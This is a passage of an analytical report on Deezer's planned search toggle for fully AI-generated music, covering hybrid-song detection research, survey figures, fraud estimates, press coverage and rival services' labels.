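|---|---|---|
| Human singer, generated backing track | AI-assisted, so the toggle leaves it in search | AI-generated |
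| Generated singer, human band | AI-assisted, so the toggle leaves it in search | AI-generated |
| Human lyrics, generated recording | Probably fully AI-generated, so the toggle hides it | AI-generated |
| Human recording, AI mixing tools | Outside the toggle | AI-assisted at most |

### A trace in only one stem

If only the vocals come from a generator, only the vocal stem has the decoder's spectral peaks, and the other instruments can bury them.

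Let P be the power of the generated stem at one of its peaks, B its power just beside the peak, and H the power that the human-made stems add at both frequencies. On its own, the generated stem has a peak that stands out by a factor of P/B. In the mix, the factor is roughly:

(P + H) / (B + H)

With P = 4 and B = 1, the peak is four times as strong as its surroundings. If the band adds H = 9 to both, the peak is still there but is only 13/10, or 1.3, times as strong as its surroundings.

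Rigaud and colleagues measured how partial use of AI affects the peak-based detector that Deezer's researchers had published a year earlier. They took 150 songs from MUSDB18-HQ, a dataset with separate stems, and divided each into vocals and accompaniment. To imitate AI generation, they passed one part, both or neither through the neural codec Encodec. They then combined the parts at five volume settings, making 3,000 mixes.

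The detector made no mistakes on songs that were wholly human-made or wholly processed. The table shows how often it flagged the hybrids as AI-generated.

| Volume change applied to the generated part | Generated vocals, real accompaniment | Real vocals, generated accompaniment |
|---|---|---|
| −12 decibels | 12.0% | 97.3% |
| −6 decibels | 31.3% | 98.7% |
| None | 55.3% | 98.7% |
| +6 decibels | 78.7% | 99.3% |
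| +12 decibels | 88.7% | 100% |

The researchers attribute the difference mostly to drums. Accompaniment with percussion usually dominates the high frequencies that the detector examines. Vocals also come and go, so they contribute less to a spectrum averaged over the whole song.

Under Deezer's definition, a song with a human singer and a generated backing track is AI-assisted, but the published method flags nearly all such songs as fully AI-generated. Unless other layers of the detection tool correct this, the toggle could hide music that Lanternier has said it won't affect. At normal volume, the detector misses almost half of the songs that combine a human band with a generated singer. These results come from simulated mixes without mastering, so the exact percentages may not carry over to commercial releases.

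### Finding out which part is generated

Rigaud and colleagues tried splitting songs into stems with the source separation program HTDemucs and testing each stem, but this failed badly. When real vocals accompanied a generated backing track, the detector classified the separated vocals as generated 94.7% of the time, apparently because separation had spread the peaks from the backing track into the vocals.

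Their alternative tests the mix and uses separation only to estimate how loud each part is:

1. A detector scores overlapping two-second pieces of the mix from 0 (real) to 1 (generated).
2. HTDemucs estimates the relative energy of the vocals and accompaniment in 16 frequency bands.
3. A small neural network combines the score and the energies to estimate whether the vocals are generated. Another does the same for the accompaniment.
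4. The system averages the estimates over the song and classifies a part as generated if the average is above 0.5.

Relative energy helps because it limits the possible explanations for a score. If the accompaniment is much louder than the vocals and the mix gets a middling score, the vocals are probably the generated part. A generated accompaniment would have pushed the score towards 1, and two real parts would have kept it near 0. But if the score is close to 1, quiet vocals could be either real or generated, so the system can't reliably classify them.

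With this method, the error rate for real vocals over a generated accompaniment fell from 94.7% to 26.2%, but the system would still wrongly label about one in four of these singers as artificial. The error rate may be higher on other music, because HTDemucs was trained to separate music using the same dataset.

Real songs have more than two stems, and training a separate network for each instrument soon becomes impractical. *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin, 2026), from New York University and Deezer Research, presents one model for any stem. The model divides the spectrum into 32 bands and estimates how likely each band is to contain generated sound in every quarter of a second, producing a map called an inspectrogram. A second map shows where a given stem supplies most of the energy. If the areas likely to contain generated sound match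 those where the guitar dominates, the guitar is probably generated.

The researchers trained the model on MUSDB18-HQ, using all 16 combinations of real and processed vocals, drums, bass and other instruments for each song. They tested it on 15 held-back songs and on one hybrid version of each of 240 songs from another dataset, MoisesDB. It detected generated vocals and drums well in both tests. It also detected generated guitar fairly accurately when it had the original stems, although it had never trained on guitar separately. For piano, false positives rose noticeably when they used separated stems, which a streaming service would have to use.

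In early experiments with separated stems, the model did no better than chance on bass, so the researchers excluded bass from the final targets. HTDemucs discards much of the bass's higher-frequency sound, and the inspectrogram is reliable only from about 3 kHz upwards. The researchers also assumed that each stem was either wholly real or wholly generated, which would not be true of a vocal track with a human verse and a generated chorus.

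### Estimating how much is generated

Instead of identifying the generated parts, a service could estimate their share of the sound. Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and the music technology company BMAT, define that share as:

α = energy of the generated stems ÷ energy of all stems

If a song's vocals, drums, bass and guitar have energies of 3, 4, 2 and 1, α is 0.4 when only the drums are AI-generated and 0.3 when only the vocals are.

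The researchers took 240 MoisesDB songs with two to ten stems and made every combination of real stems and stems processed with Encodec, for a total of 21,212 mixes. They first tested a conventional neural network trained only on wholly real and wholly processed music. Its typical score stayed near 0.05 out of 1 until generated stems supplied half the energy, then rose to about 0.97 when they supplied over 90%. The network would therefore usually classify a song as human-made even if generated stems supplied 45% of its energy.

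This seems to contradict Rigaud and colleagues, whose detector flagged almost every generated accompaniment, but the two teams used different detectors. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues copied the neural network from Deezer's earlier reconstruction experiment, while Rigaud and colleagues used the peak-based method, which is closer to what Deezer runs. An accompaniment can also easily contain more than half of a song's energy.

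A second network, trained to estimate α directly, did much better. On 1,792 mixes from 24 unseen songs, its estimates were off by an average of 0.076, or about eight percentage points, and explained 85% of the variation in α. Drums and guitar were again easier to detect than vocals and bass. The network tended to give entirely human-made songs a score of 0.05 to 0.10, so a song with no AI in it could easily get a "7% AI" notice.

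Even a perfect estimate of α would not measure creative contribution. A generated lead singer might supply less energy than a generated drum part, but many listeners would care more about the singer.

### What accuracy would a label or filter need?

The accuracy a detector needs depends on what the label states, and none of the three research teams proposes a figure. A notice that a song "contains AI-generated audio" only requires separating wholly human recordings from everything else. The peak-based detector is already fairly good at this. Rigaud and colleagues reported no false positives among the roughly 7,500 human-made recordings in their main test set. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate for similar music could still be as high as 0.04%, or about 38 songs a day if 95,000 human-made tracks arrive daily. Many songs with generated vocals would also lack the notice.

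False positives matter more when hybrids are rare. Nobody has published a reliable count of hybrids on Deezer, but suppose they make up 5,000 of those 95,000 tracks and a detector finds 90% of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would label 4,500 hybrids correctly and 900 human-made songs wrongly, so one label in six would be false. With a rate of 0.01%, only nine labels would be false.

A reasonable minimum standard for a filter would be the rate Deezer claims for fully AI-generated music, fewer than one false flag per 10,000 authentic songs. The filter should reach that rate on mastered songs with stems from real generators, since all three teams used Encodec as a substitute for those generators. A label could miss more tracks than a filter and still be acceptable, provided that listeners don't take a missing label as proof of human work. Its false-positive rate couldn't be much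 higher, though, because a false label also hurts a musician.

Labels that say which part of a song is AI-generated need further work. An error rate of 26.2% for some real singers is far too high, and Rigaud and colleagues call their system's performance "still modest". They recommend careful tuning and a way for artists to contest decisions. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues also don't consider their model ready for use.

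Deezer could start by asking artists to declare any use of AI. iMusician already advises musicians to disclose partial use. Artists know things that no audio test can reveal, such as who wrote the lyrics, but those who most want to avoid a label have the least reason to be honest.

### What listeners accept

Deezer doesn't offer a label for AI-assisted music, but its November 2026 survey, which Ipsos carried out in eight countries, suggests that people want one. About 80% of respondents agreed that services should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. In France, support was slightly higher for labelling AI-assisted music (90%) than fully AI-generated music (88%).

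People can want a label on music they don't object to. Among respondents, 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% found it acceptable for that artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks. The other 55% didn't necessarily object, since some may have been neutral or unsure. "Produce" can also mean anything from adjusting a recording to creating most of its sound.

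Attitudes differ widely between countries. In Brazil, 61% of respondents agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across the survey. In the United States, the figure fell by 17 percentage points in a year to 37%. The survey's question about filtering covered only fully AI-generated music, so it doesn't show how many people would hide a song with a human singer and a generated backing track.

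### Should the filter stay narrow?

The best argument for a narrow filter is that it would rest on clearer evidence. Detectors make few mistakes on songs from familiar generators, while stem detection is still limited to laboratory simulations. A wider filter would probably also hide songs by musicians who, like Hellthoven, say they use AI only for technical work.

A narrow filter also fits Deezer's stated purpose. Lanternier told the Associated Press in 2025 that using AI to make music is fine as long as there is an artist behind it. In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, Moussallam described the real opponents as people who automatically generate thousands of songs and upload them in batches. A singer who records her own vocals over a generated instrumental is doing something quite different.

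The argument against hiding only "fully" AI-generated songs is that a small human addition may be enough to exempt a song. Someone could add a recorded tambourine to a generated song and argue that it no longer qualifies. The detector might still flag the song, but Deezer's wording would give the uploader grounds for an appeal. An uploader could also put generated vocals over a stock recording of human musicians, a combination the published detector often misses. A script could do this thousands of times, so human-made sound in a song doesn't prove that there is an artist behind it.

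Listeners who dislike artificial voices also get little from a filter that doesn't hide songs with a generated singer and a real band. ARIA's rule would serve them better, but Deezer can't yet apply it reliably from the audio alone. For now, the narrow filter is easier to defend, especially if Deezer labels songs with declared AI assistance and states how much human work exempts a track from the filter. Deezer also needs to check that its detection tool applies the same threshold, because the published detector would hide many of the songs with human singers that are supposed to stay visible under the policy.

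## Do listeners want a filter, and why did Deezer choose a switch over a ban?

When Deezer announced the toggle, Lanternier cited "a clear user demand" for it. Wendel backed this up with a survey that Deezer had commissioned in 2025, in which 45% of music streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Five weeks after the announcement, Deezer published a second edition of the survey, in which the share was 41%.

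### Two surveys for the same client

The market research company Ipsos ran both surveys, each with 9,000 respondents in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. According to Deezer's notes on the first survey, Ipsos questioned adults aged 18 to 65 online from 6 to 10 October 2025 and used quotas to match each country's population.

The results on filtering cover only the respondents who streamed music, about three quarters of the total (6,791 people in 2025 and 6,672 in 2026). They could use any streaming service, so the surveys measure demand among streaming users in general, not Deezer's listeners in particular.

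Deezer paid for the research and benefits if people want AI music labelled and filtered, especially since it began selling its detection tool in January 2026. This doesn't make the answers unreliable, but a client can influence which questions Ipsos asks and which answers go in the headline. Deezer's headline in November 2026 was that 80% want labels, while the lower figure for filtering appeared much further down.

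### How many people would use a filter?

The 2025 figures below come from Deezer's press release on the first survey. For 2026, Deezer reported the shares for filtering and curiosity, and *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) gives the share who would skip AI songs.

| Music streaming users who | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| would like to filter out fully AI-generated music | 45% | 41% |
| would skip it without listening | 40% | 43% |
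| would listen at least once, out of curiosity | 66% | 61% |

The fall from 45% to 41% probably reflects a slight drop in demand for a filter, though it's unclear whether Deezer considers it significant. Deezer's release says that results without a marked change were stable or didn't differ significantly from 2025. The 61% is marked "-5 pts", but the 41% is unmarked, so by that rule the fall apparently isn't significant. That would be surprising, because Deezer marks a two-point fall in trust in AI as a real change, and in random samples of this size chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 1.7 percentage points. People who answer online surveys aren't a random sample, though, so the 1.7 points are only a guide.

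The fall doesn't seem to mean that people are warming to AI music, since fewer are curious about it and more would skip it. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reported that in a separate survey by the entertainment research company Luminate, net interest in AI use in music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. People who are uncomfortable with it therefore outnumber those who are comfortable by a growing margin, while about a third were indifferent. Luminate also asked about partial uses of AI, such as writing lyrics, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Deezer's.

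In 2025 the share of streaming users who wanted a filter and the share who were curious about AI music added up to 111%, so at least 11% must have given both answers. The two can be compatible, since someone might want to hear what an AI song sounds like and then never see another one in search results, which a switch allows and a ban doesn't.

The 41% probably overstates how many people would turn the toggle on, because telling a pollster that you would like a filter is easier than finding it in the settings. Deezer also describes the question as about filtering AI music from the respondent's "music streaming platform", which is broader than filtering search results. Once the toggle is available, the share of listeners who activate it will measure demand better than either survey.

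### Can 97% of people really not tell the difference?

The first survey began with a listening test of two AI-generated songs and one human-made song, and Deezer announced that 97% of participants "couldn't tell the difference". Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) called AI music "virtually undetectable" in its headline.

The 97% depends heavily on how Ipsos scored the answers. O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, on the news site The Verge, that participants had to judge which of the three tracks, if any, were fully AI-generated. Anyone who misjudged even one track counted among the 97%.

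The Independent described an easier test, in which participants failed to pick out the one human-made song. O'Brien's account is more convincing because Deezer had sent him the tracks and his account matches Deezer's description of the task.

Under O'Brien's rule, someone who tossed a coin for each track would pass one time in eight:

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

About 1,125 of the 9,000 participants would then have passed. Only about 270, or 3%, did. People who couldn't hear a difference should have done better, so something else must have lowered the pass rate.

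One possible reason is that participants tended to assume a song was human-made. Suppose that they can't hear any difference and call each track AI-generated with probability q. To pass, they have to call both AI songs AI-generated and the third song human-made:

chance of passing = q × q × (1 − q)

If q is 0.5, the result is 12.5%, as with the coin. If q is about 0.19, it is 3%. So listeners who can't tell the difference but call about four in five tracks human-made would produce Deezer's result, and they would judge about 40% of individual tracks correctly.

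O'Brien's small test fits this estimate. He played the three tracks to ten people, and 43% of their answers were correct. One person got all three right. Several said they had answered that an AI-generated song was real because it sounded so obviously artificial that they suspected a trap.

The answer options might also matter. If participants could choose "don't know" for each track, someone answering at random would get all three tracks right only one time in 27, or 3.7%. Neither Deezer nor O'Brien mentions such an option.

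Three songs are also a very small selection. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. If that recording sounded odd to modern listeners, it would have lowered the pass rate. A test with a current pop song or a solo piano piece could have given a very different result.

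A study with many more songs supports a weaker version of Deezer's claim, that many people find AI music hard to recognise. Researchers collected thousands of Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit and played participants pairs of tracks. Scientific American reported that participants identified the AI song 53% of the time, close to guessing, though the result depended on how similar the two songs were. Deezer's 97% figure is the share of people who failed one strict test, and doesn't mean that only 3% can ever hear a difference.

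### What people think is in their playlists

Listeners who can't recognise AI music may have saved some without knowing it. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer compared this with its data on more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026. Nearly 57% of them had at least one such track. The figure Deezer reported for newcomers in June was 43%.

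The comparison is suggestive, but the two figures describe different people. The 74% comes from a survey in eight countries, while the 57% covers only people who had just switched to Deezer and brought their music with them. Reuters also noted this limit on the October figure.

Newcomers may have more AI music than other listeners. Some probably left their old service because it kept recommending AI songs, like the forum user who joined Deezer for its AI tag. People who transfer a collection may also have a larger one, which would make them much more likely to be counted, since the measure includes anyone with a single AI track. If one saved song in 1,000 is AI-generated and such songs are spread at random, a person with 100 songs has about a 10% chance of having at least one, and a person with 850 songs has a 57% chance.

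Larger collections are also more likely to contain a song that the detection tool wrongly flags. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the upper limit Deezer claims, about 8% of people with 850 human-made songs would have at least one flagged as AI. Mistakes may be rarer on well-known songs, so the real effect could be smaller, but some of the 57% may have no AI music.

Still, many people are probably wrong about their playlists. If the newcomers had answered like the survey respondents, at least 31% of them would have had an AI track while believing they had none, because 74% and 57% add up to 31 points more than 100%.

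The increase from 43% to 57% is harder to interpret. More AI music may have reached people's playlists over the summer. Deezer may also have improved its detection tool or attracted a different mix of newcomers.

### What users have asked for

Some listeners want to hide AI music even though people often can't hear the difference. In the Spotify forum thread *Setting to turn off AI generated material*, the user to_dave007 wrote about liking some songs by an act called Noah Nine and adding them to a playlist. But to_dave007 wanted music by people, and after finding out that the singer wasn't human, deleted all the songs and asked for a setting to block AI music entirely.

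The person who started the thread was tired of researching whether each suggestion was AI-generated and wanted a simple switch. falenn, who had built neural networks, wanted to hear talent that people had "worked hard to develop". BobbyG5 thought labels weren't enough and asked Spotify to keep AI artists out of its algorithmic playlists and radio. ALTPlaylists threatened to move to Tidal unless Spotify started labelling AI music.

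Most of these complaints are about recommendations, and Deezer already keeps AI music out of those for everyone. The complaints are good evidence of demand for that older filter, but weaker evidence that people need one in search.

Some users on Deezer's forum asked in 2025 for a way to opt out of AI-generated music. Others wanted it removed altogether, and two had asked for this within a week of Jaime.Deezer's post about the AI tag. In September, a Dutch-speaking user proposed an off button and argued that it would benefit Deezer's cultural value. Not everyone was hostile, and one person who had never heard an AI track asked for a link to one.

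Forum threads show what people dislike, but they can't show how common these views are, because people who don't mind AI music have little reason to join a thread about switching it off. The surveys give a better idea of numbers.

### What would a search filter do about fraud?

Deezer also presents its measures against AI music as a defence of musicians' income. Fully AI-generated tracks received about 0.5% of plays in November 2025 and between 1% and 3% by the summer of 2026. Up to 85% of plays of these tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue, according to Deezer's July 2026 release. Deezer withholds royalties on the plays it identifies as fraudulent.

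In a month with 100 million plays, AI tracks would receive 1 to 3 million. If 85% of those were fraudulent, 150,000 to 450,000 would be genuine, or less than half a percent of all plays. "Up to 85%" is a maximum, so the genuine share may be higher at times. Even so, detected AI music currently takes little money from other artists on Deezer, as long as the company catches the fraud.

By the same figures, most streaming fraud on Deezer probably doesn't involve detected AI music. An 8% fraud rate would mean 8 million fraudulent plays in that month, of which AI tracks would account for 0.85 to 2.55 million, or roughly a tenth to a third. This estimate combines AI music's 2026 share of plays with fraud rates from 2025. AI music had a smaller share of plays in 2025, so its share of that year's fraud was probably smaller too. Even a ban on detected AI tracks wouldn't stop most of the fraud.

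A search filter would do much less, because bots don't need to search for music that their owner has uploaded. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a case in which a North Carolina musician pleaded guilty to using bot accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. The scheme brought in more than $8 million in royalties. At most, a filter would deprive fraudsters of some genuine plays that might make the fake ones harder to spot.

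Changing how Deezer divides royalties could have a larger effect. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer veut changer la façon dont les artistes sont payés* that by the end of 2027 Deezer wants to base all royalties on what each subscriber plays. The company says it already distributes about a third of royalties this way, but the major labels haven't confirmed the timetable.

Under this system, each account can direct only its own subscription money. A bot owner might collect €47,600 from a shared pool with 5 million plays. If a subscription costs €12 and €8.40 of it goes to royalties, he would need nearly 5,700 accounts to collect the same amount under this system, and they would cost him about €68,000. He could still profit from stolen accounts. A listener who never plays AI music would also know that none of her subscription goes to it, whether or not she uses the toggle.

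### A switch, a default or a ban

Deezer therefore has to justify the toggle mainly as a service to listeners. Its stated reason is "transparency and choice", and Lanternier has defended keeping AI music available and paying for it. In a November interview with Reuters, he said listeners replay AI songs they like as they would any other, though with "much less attachment to AI artists". Deezer believes such music "brings value to the user", and Lanternier argued that if people want to listen to it, somebody has to be paid.

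Some AI acts have an audience. Xania Monet, an invented R&B singer, has appeared on the Billboard charts. Michigan Public reported that the poet Telisha "Nikki" Jones writes the words and uses Suno to turn them into songs. Deezer would probably class these songs as fully AI-generated. The toggle lets people who want only human performers hide the songs while fans keep listening, whereas a ban would remove them for everyone.

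A switch also limits the harm when the detection tool is wrong. If 10% of listeners turned the switch on, a wrongly flagged singer's music would disappear from search for only that 10%. If Deezer hid AI music by default and 10% of listeners turned the filter off, her music would disappear for the other 90%. Under a ban, nobody could play it on Deezer. Since Deezer hasn't explained how it handles appeals, this is a strong reason to prefer a switch that is off by default.

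Bandcamp, where musicians sell their music directly to fans, chose the strictest option. We Rave You (2026), a dance music magazine, reported that Bandcamp had banned all AI-generated music earlier in the year. A ban is easy to explain, and it covers playlists, libraries and links as well as search. It also addresses the complaint of the artists' groups that signed an open letter called "Say No To Suno" in February 2026. They argued that AI songs dilute the royalties of the musicians whose work the generators were trained on.

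A ban needs a clear definition of AI music and a reliable way to detect it. Hellthoven, the throat singer whose distributor flagged albums with human vocals as AI, reported losing access to Bandcamp. Banning AI music from Deezer would also involve the labels and distributors that deliver music to the service. Wendel listed a new supplier policy, removal and demonetisation as possible steps that "need to be based on careful consideration", but didn't explain what Deezer still has to consider.

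Deezer's July plan to delete AI tracks that nobody plays or that people use for fraud shows that it already accepts removal in some cases. Complete Music Update pointed out that services had deleted AI tracks mostly because of manipulated plays, so deleting unplayed ones goes further. Deezer seems to object specifically to removing AI music that people listen to.

Between a switch and a ban, a service could refuse to pay for AI music, as Tidal has chosen to do, according to Complete Music Update. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 69% of respondents thought that fully AI-generated music should earn less than human-made music. Refusing to pay would save Deezer little, because AI tracks get so few genuine plays. It would also affect people like Jones more than fraudsters, whose detected plays already earn nothing.

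The case for hiding AI music by default is stronger than the case for a ban. Listeners who believe their playlists contain no AI music have no reason to look for a switch, and they may not recognise an AI act in their search results. Deezer didn't wait for listeners to opt out before removing AI tracks from recommendations, and the public seems comfortable with some restrictions that apply to everyone. In the 2026 survey, 60% said fully AI-generated songs don't belong in the main charts alongside human-made ones. Reuters reported that Deezer already excludes them from its charts.

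Search differs from recommendations, though, because the listener has asked for something. A fan who types "Xania Monet" and finds nothing might reasonably think the app is broken. Most streaming users didn't say they wanted a filter, so hiding AI music from all of them would be hard to defend as a response to demand. Deezer could instead ask each listener once, when the toggle arrives in the app, whether to show AI-generated music in search. That would reach people who never open their settings and leave the decision to them.

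## How did the press and users receive it, and what do rival services offer?

Several technology sites greeted the toggle warmly, and some of their writers wanted it on other services too. In *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music*, Bonk (2026) introduced the news on the American site Engadget with "Good riddance." Less than two hours earlier, in *YouTube Music adds new labels for AI-generated content*, Bonk (2026) had responded to the rival service's labels with "Now please let us hide all of it."

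The Polish site Spider's Web covered the switch in *Deezer wprowadza cudowny przycisk. Poprosimy na Spotify* (2026), roughly "Deezer introduces a wonderful button. On Spotify too, please". Its writer, Malwina Kuśmierek, wrote that Spotify also takes measures against AI-generated music but gives listeners no comparable option.

A writer for Digimuziek, a Dutch site about streaming, had been trying out Deezer as a replacement for Spotify and counted the toggle in Deezer's favour. The writer warned, however, that detection is never perfect and that it is unclear what counts as "fully" AI-generated music, and told people who make such music to expect it to become less and less visible on Deezer.

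Digimuziek argued that people want to avoid AI music less because of its quality than because they value freedom of choice and fairness to artists. It inferred this from Deezer's first survey, in which hardly anyone passed the listening test but 45% of streaming users wanted a filter. The Spotify user who deleted Noah Nine's songs despite liking them fits this view.

The site has a stake in the subject because it offers AI Spotter, an extension that identifies AI artists on Spotify and can block them. The article on Deezer's toggle recommends the extension to Spotify users.

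Two German reports were more neutral. Nehrkorn (2026), in *Deezer lässt KI-Musik per Schalter verstummen*, summarised the announcement for the trade magazine MusikWoche, and Chris (2026), in *Deezer kündigt Schalter gegen KI-Flut an*, did the same for ifun.de. Neither discussed how often the detection tool makes mistakes. Nehrkorn, unlike Chris, mentioned that Deezer had commissioned the survey that produced the 45% figure.

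Nehrkorn, Chris and Digimuziek quoted only Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier. Their reports therefore don't include the views of the people with the most to lose from the toggle, such as singers whose music Deezer might flag by mistake or people whose AI songs have real fans.

In the summer of 2026, the record industry bodies RIAA and IFPI, the organisation behind the Grammys and the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA called for services to adopt a shared system for labelling songs as "AI-Generated" or "AI-Assisted", according to Free Press Journal's *YouTube Music Begins Labelling AI-Generated Songs*. This doesn't mean they support a filter like Deezer's, and the "AI-Assisted" label would apply to songs by many of their own members.

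### Which reports went beyond the announcement?

L'Internaute published the least accurate report, about an hour and a half after Deezer's announcement. It wrote in its summary that users could now exclude all AI-generated music from their searches and playlist. But Deezer had only promised the toggle, it covers only fully AI-generated music, and Deezer had mentioned search results but not playlists. The article's headline, unlike its summary, correctly used the future tense.

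The writer may have been thinking of Deezer's recommendations, which leave out AI tracks. But someone who had saved AI songs would reasonably expect the setting to remove them, and would waste time looking for a switch that didn't exist.

McKerrell used the word "now" in a What Hi-Fi? headline on 22 October, nine days after the announcement. Readers who had seen the earlier news could easily have concluded that Deezer had since released the toggle.

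Digimuziek's otherwise careful article doesn't mention search. It says AI music will disappear from the user's listening sessions, which would also cover saved songs, links and other people's playlists. Kuśmierek described the search filter correctly, but under a subheading about listening "completely free of AI", which no filter that depends on detection can guarantee.

Kuśmierek also wrote that Deezer was responding to growing interest among users. Lanternier had claimed only "a clear user demand", and the survey he relied on couldn't show a trend because it was Deezer's first of its kind. The second survey, in November, showed no growth either.

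Nehrkorn reported that AI tracks had made up more than half of new uploads on average over a month. This may be a mistake, since Wendel claimed it only for peak days.

Boero and Chris correctly reported both main points, that the switch would filter search results and that it would arrive by the end of the year. Most of the errors in other coverage were in headlines, subheadings and summaries, which are all that many people read. Deezer's own headline made such errors more likely by promising to "fully exclude" AI music from the streaming experience.

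### What did users say?

Chris's report on ifun.de, a site mainly about Apple products, drew nine comments in less than two hours. They are a small sample of reactions from people who may not even use Deezer:

- flumsi approved of the toggle, has no interest in AI songs and expects billions more of them.
- Another reader hoped that Spotify would follow and thought it couldn't be very hard.
- iPhoneAndy called many AI songs an enrichment, had discovered a lot of great ones, and asked who cares how a song was made if people like it.
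- Jan asked, seriously, whether the filter could work the other way round, to try a week of nothing but AI music.
- Zombie also wanted a filter that shows only AI music, but added a smiley.
- vegiwhopper joked that there soon wouldn't be much left to hear.
- Nookiezilla joked that the toggle was arriving just in time for the next price increase.

One of the remaining two comments praised an unspecified argument, and the other was about sound quality. Only two of the nine comments clearly favoured a filter like Deezer's, and two asked for its opposite. Nine comments are too few to justify calculating percentages or concluding that opinion is evenly divided.

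The comments raise the possibility of an AI-only mode, which Deezer hasn't mentioned. Deezer could build one from the classifications it already has, and people like Jan would find it useful because Flow doesn't recommend AI tracks even to listeners who want them. However, a wrongly flagged band would appear in a list of artificial acts, which could embarrass it more than being absent from some searches.

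Digimuziek said that about 15,000 Spotify users have asked for something similar, and predicted that they would be very jealous of Deezer's switch. It linked to a thread on Spotify's forum about marking or disabling AI-generated songs. The thread is better evidence of interest than nine comments, but it counts only supporters. Some of them might be satisfied with a label, since the request covers both marking and disabling songs.

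### What do rival services offer?

In mid-October 2026, press reports described no working filter for AI music on YouTube Music, Spotify, Apple Music or Tidal. All four had introduced or promised labels, and YouTube was reportedly developing a filter.

YouTube Music began labelling songs on 14 October, the day after Deezer announced its toggle. It labels songs "created primarily using generative AI" (Li, 2026, *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*), and gives the example of a song whose composition and vocals both come from a generative model. YouTube finds these songs using its own detection tools and those of its music partners.

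YouTube's "primarily" is a lower threshold than Deezer's "fully". If a guitarist added a real solo to a song otherwise generated by Suno, YouTube could still label the song, while Deezer would class it as AI-assisted under its definition. McNeal (2026) pointed out in *Hate AI songs?* that songs with only minimal use of AI could go without a label.

The label appears on the player page, and listeners can tap it to read more, for example "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI." That wording is vaguer than the criterion, since "altered" could describe a human recording that someone cleaned up with software. Listeners can't tell from it how much of the song a model produced.

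Listeners see a label on the player page only after opening a song, so it can help them skip the song but not avoid starting it. McNeal's headline nevertheless suggested that listeners could use the labels to avoid AI songs. In *YouTube Music adds AI labels as synthetic songs flood streaming*, Bonggolto (2026) warned in Android Central that the change "won't clean up your feed".

ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026) relayed a report by the technology site TechCrunch that YouTube is working on an option to filter out AI music altogether. If that option covers recommendations as well as search, it would go further than Deezer's toggle alone, though Deezer already filters recommendations for everyone. YouTube could also release its filter first, because neither company has given an exact date.

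With songs labelled on YouTube Music, Deezer could no longer plausibly call itself the only streaming platform that tags AI music.

Spotify's "AI Persona" badges label artists instead of songs. By default, Spotify excludes these artists from both editorial and algorithmic recommendations, according to *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The artists presumably still appear in search results.

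Labelling a whole profile works well for an invented singer with 200 generated songs, but less well for a real musician who releases a few generated tracks among ordinary ones. Spotify can leave that musician's profile unmarked, in which case the generated tracks can stay in recommendations, or mark it and label the human-made songs too. YouTube avoids this problem by assessing each song.

### Apple's declarations and Tidal's royalties

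Apple Music relies on record labels and distributors to tag AI-generated music. It introduced AI "transparency tags" in March 2026, which were optional at first, according to Alston (2026) in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*. In an email of 20 August, Apple made the tags compulsory whenever AI created "a material portion" of the content. Listeners are due to see a "Made With AI" label on anything tagged later in 2026. ROMBO Magazine and Free Press Journal both call the label "Made by AI", which is misleading because it suggests that no human took part, while the rule also covers music made only partly with AI.

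Apple's rule is much broader than those of Deezer and YouTube. According to 凤凰网, a song that people wrote and arranged still needs a tag if AI produced a substantial part of it. The rule also covers compositions, cover art and music videos. *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* (Mendes, 2026) describes the labels as the next stage of the requirements Apple announced in March.

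*À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that Apple also has a tool for verifying the voluntary tags. In August, Oliver Schusser, the head of Apple Music, said on a Billboard podcast that more than a third of the music delivered each month was fully AI-generated, but that it received less than 0.5% of plays. The tool helps explain how Apple could produce these figures. The tags alone could hardly have given a reliable count, so Apple presumably analysed the audio.

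Schusser's figures support Deezer's claim that other services also receive large amounts of AI music. AI tracks make up a large share of deliveries to both Deezer and Apple Music, but a tiny share of listening. Their share of plays is higher on Deezer, but without fraudulent plays it would probably also be below half a percent. This comparison is fair only if Apple's figure also excludes fraudulent plays, which is unclear.

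凤凰网 says Apple shows listeners a label on AI music but does not hide the music or rank it lower. Someone who wants to avoid AI songs on Apple Music would therefore have to check each one.

Tidal has promised to label AI-generated tracks and stop them from earning royalties, according to Free Press Journal. Of the five services, it has announced the harshest financial penalty, but the effect for listeners is the same as with any other label.

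The table is current as of mid-October 2026. Apple's visible labels and Spotify's badges were planned but not yet available, so either may have appeared since.

| Service | Who decides that music is AI-generated | What the service labels | Can listeners hide it? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Deezer's detection tool | Albums with fully AI-generated tracks | From search, once the toggle arrives | Tags in use since June 2025 |
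| YouTube Music | Detection tools of YouTube and its music partners | Songs made "primarily" with generative AI | Not yet, but a filter is reportedly in development | Labels in use since 14 October 2026 |
| Spotify | Spotify, even if the artist hasn't volunteered | Artist profiles that appear AI-generated | No switch, but recommendations leave them out by default | Badges planned |
| Apple Music | Labels and distributors declare it, and Apple can check | Music, artwork and videos with "a material portion" by AI | No | Declaration compulsory, visible labels due later in 2026 |
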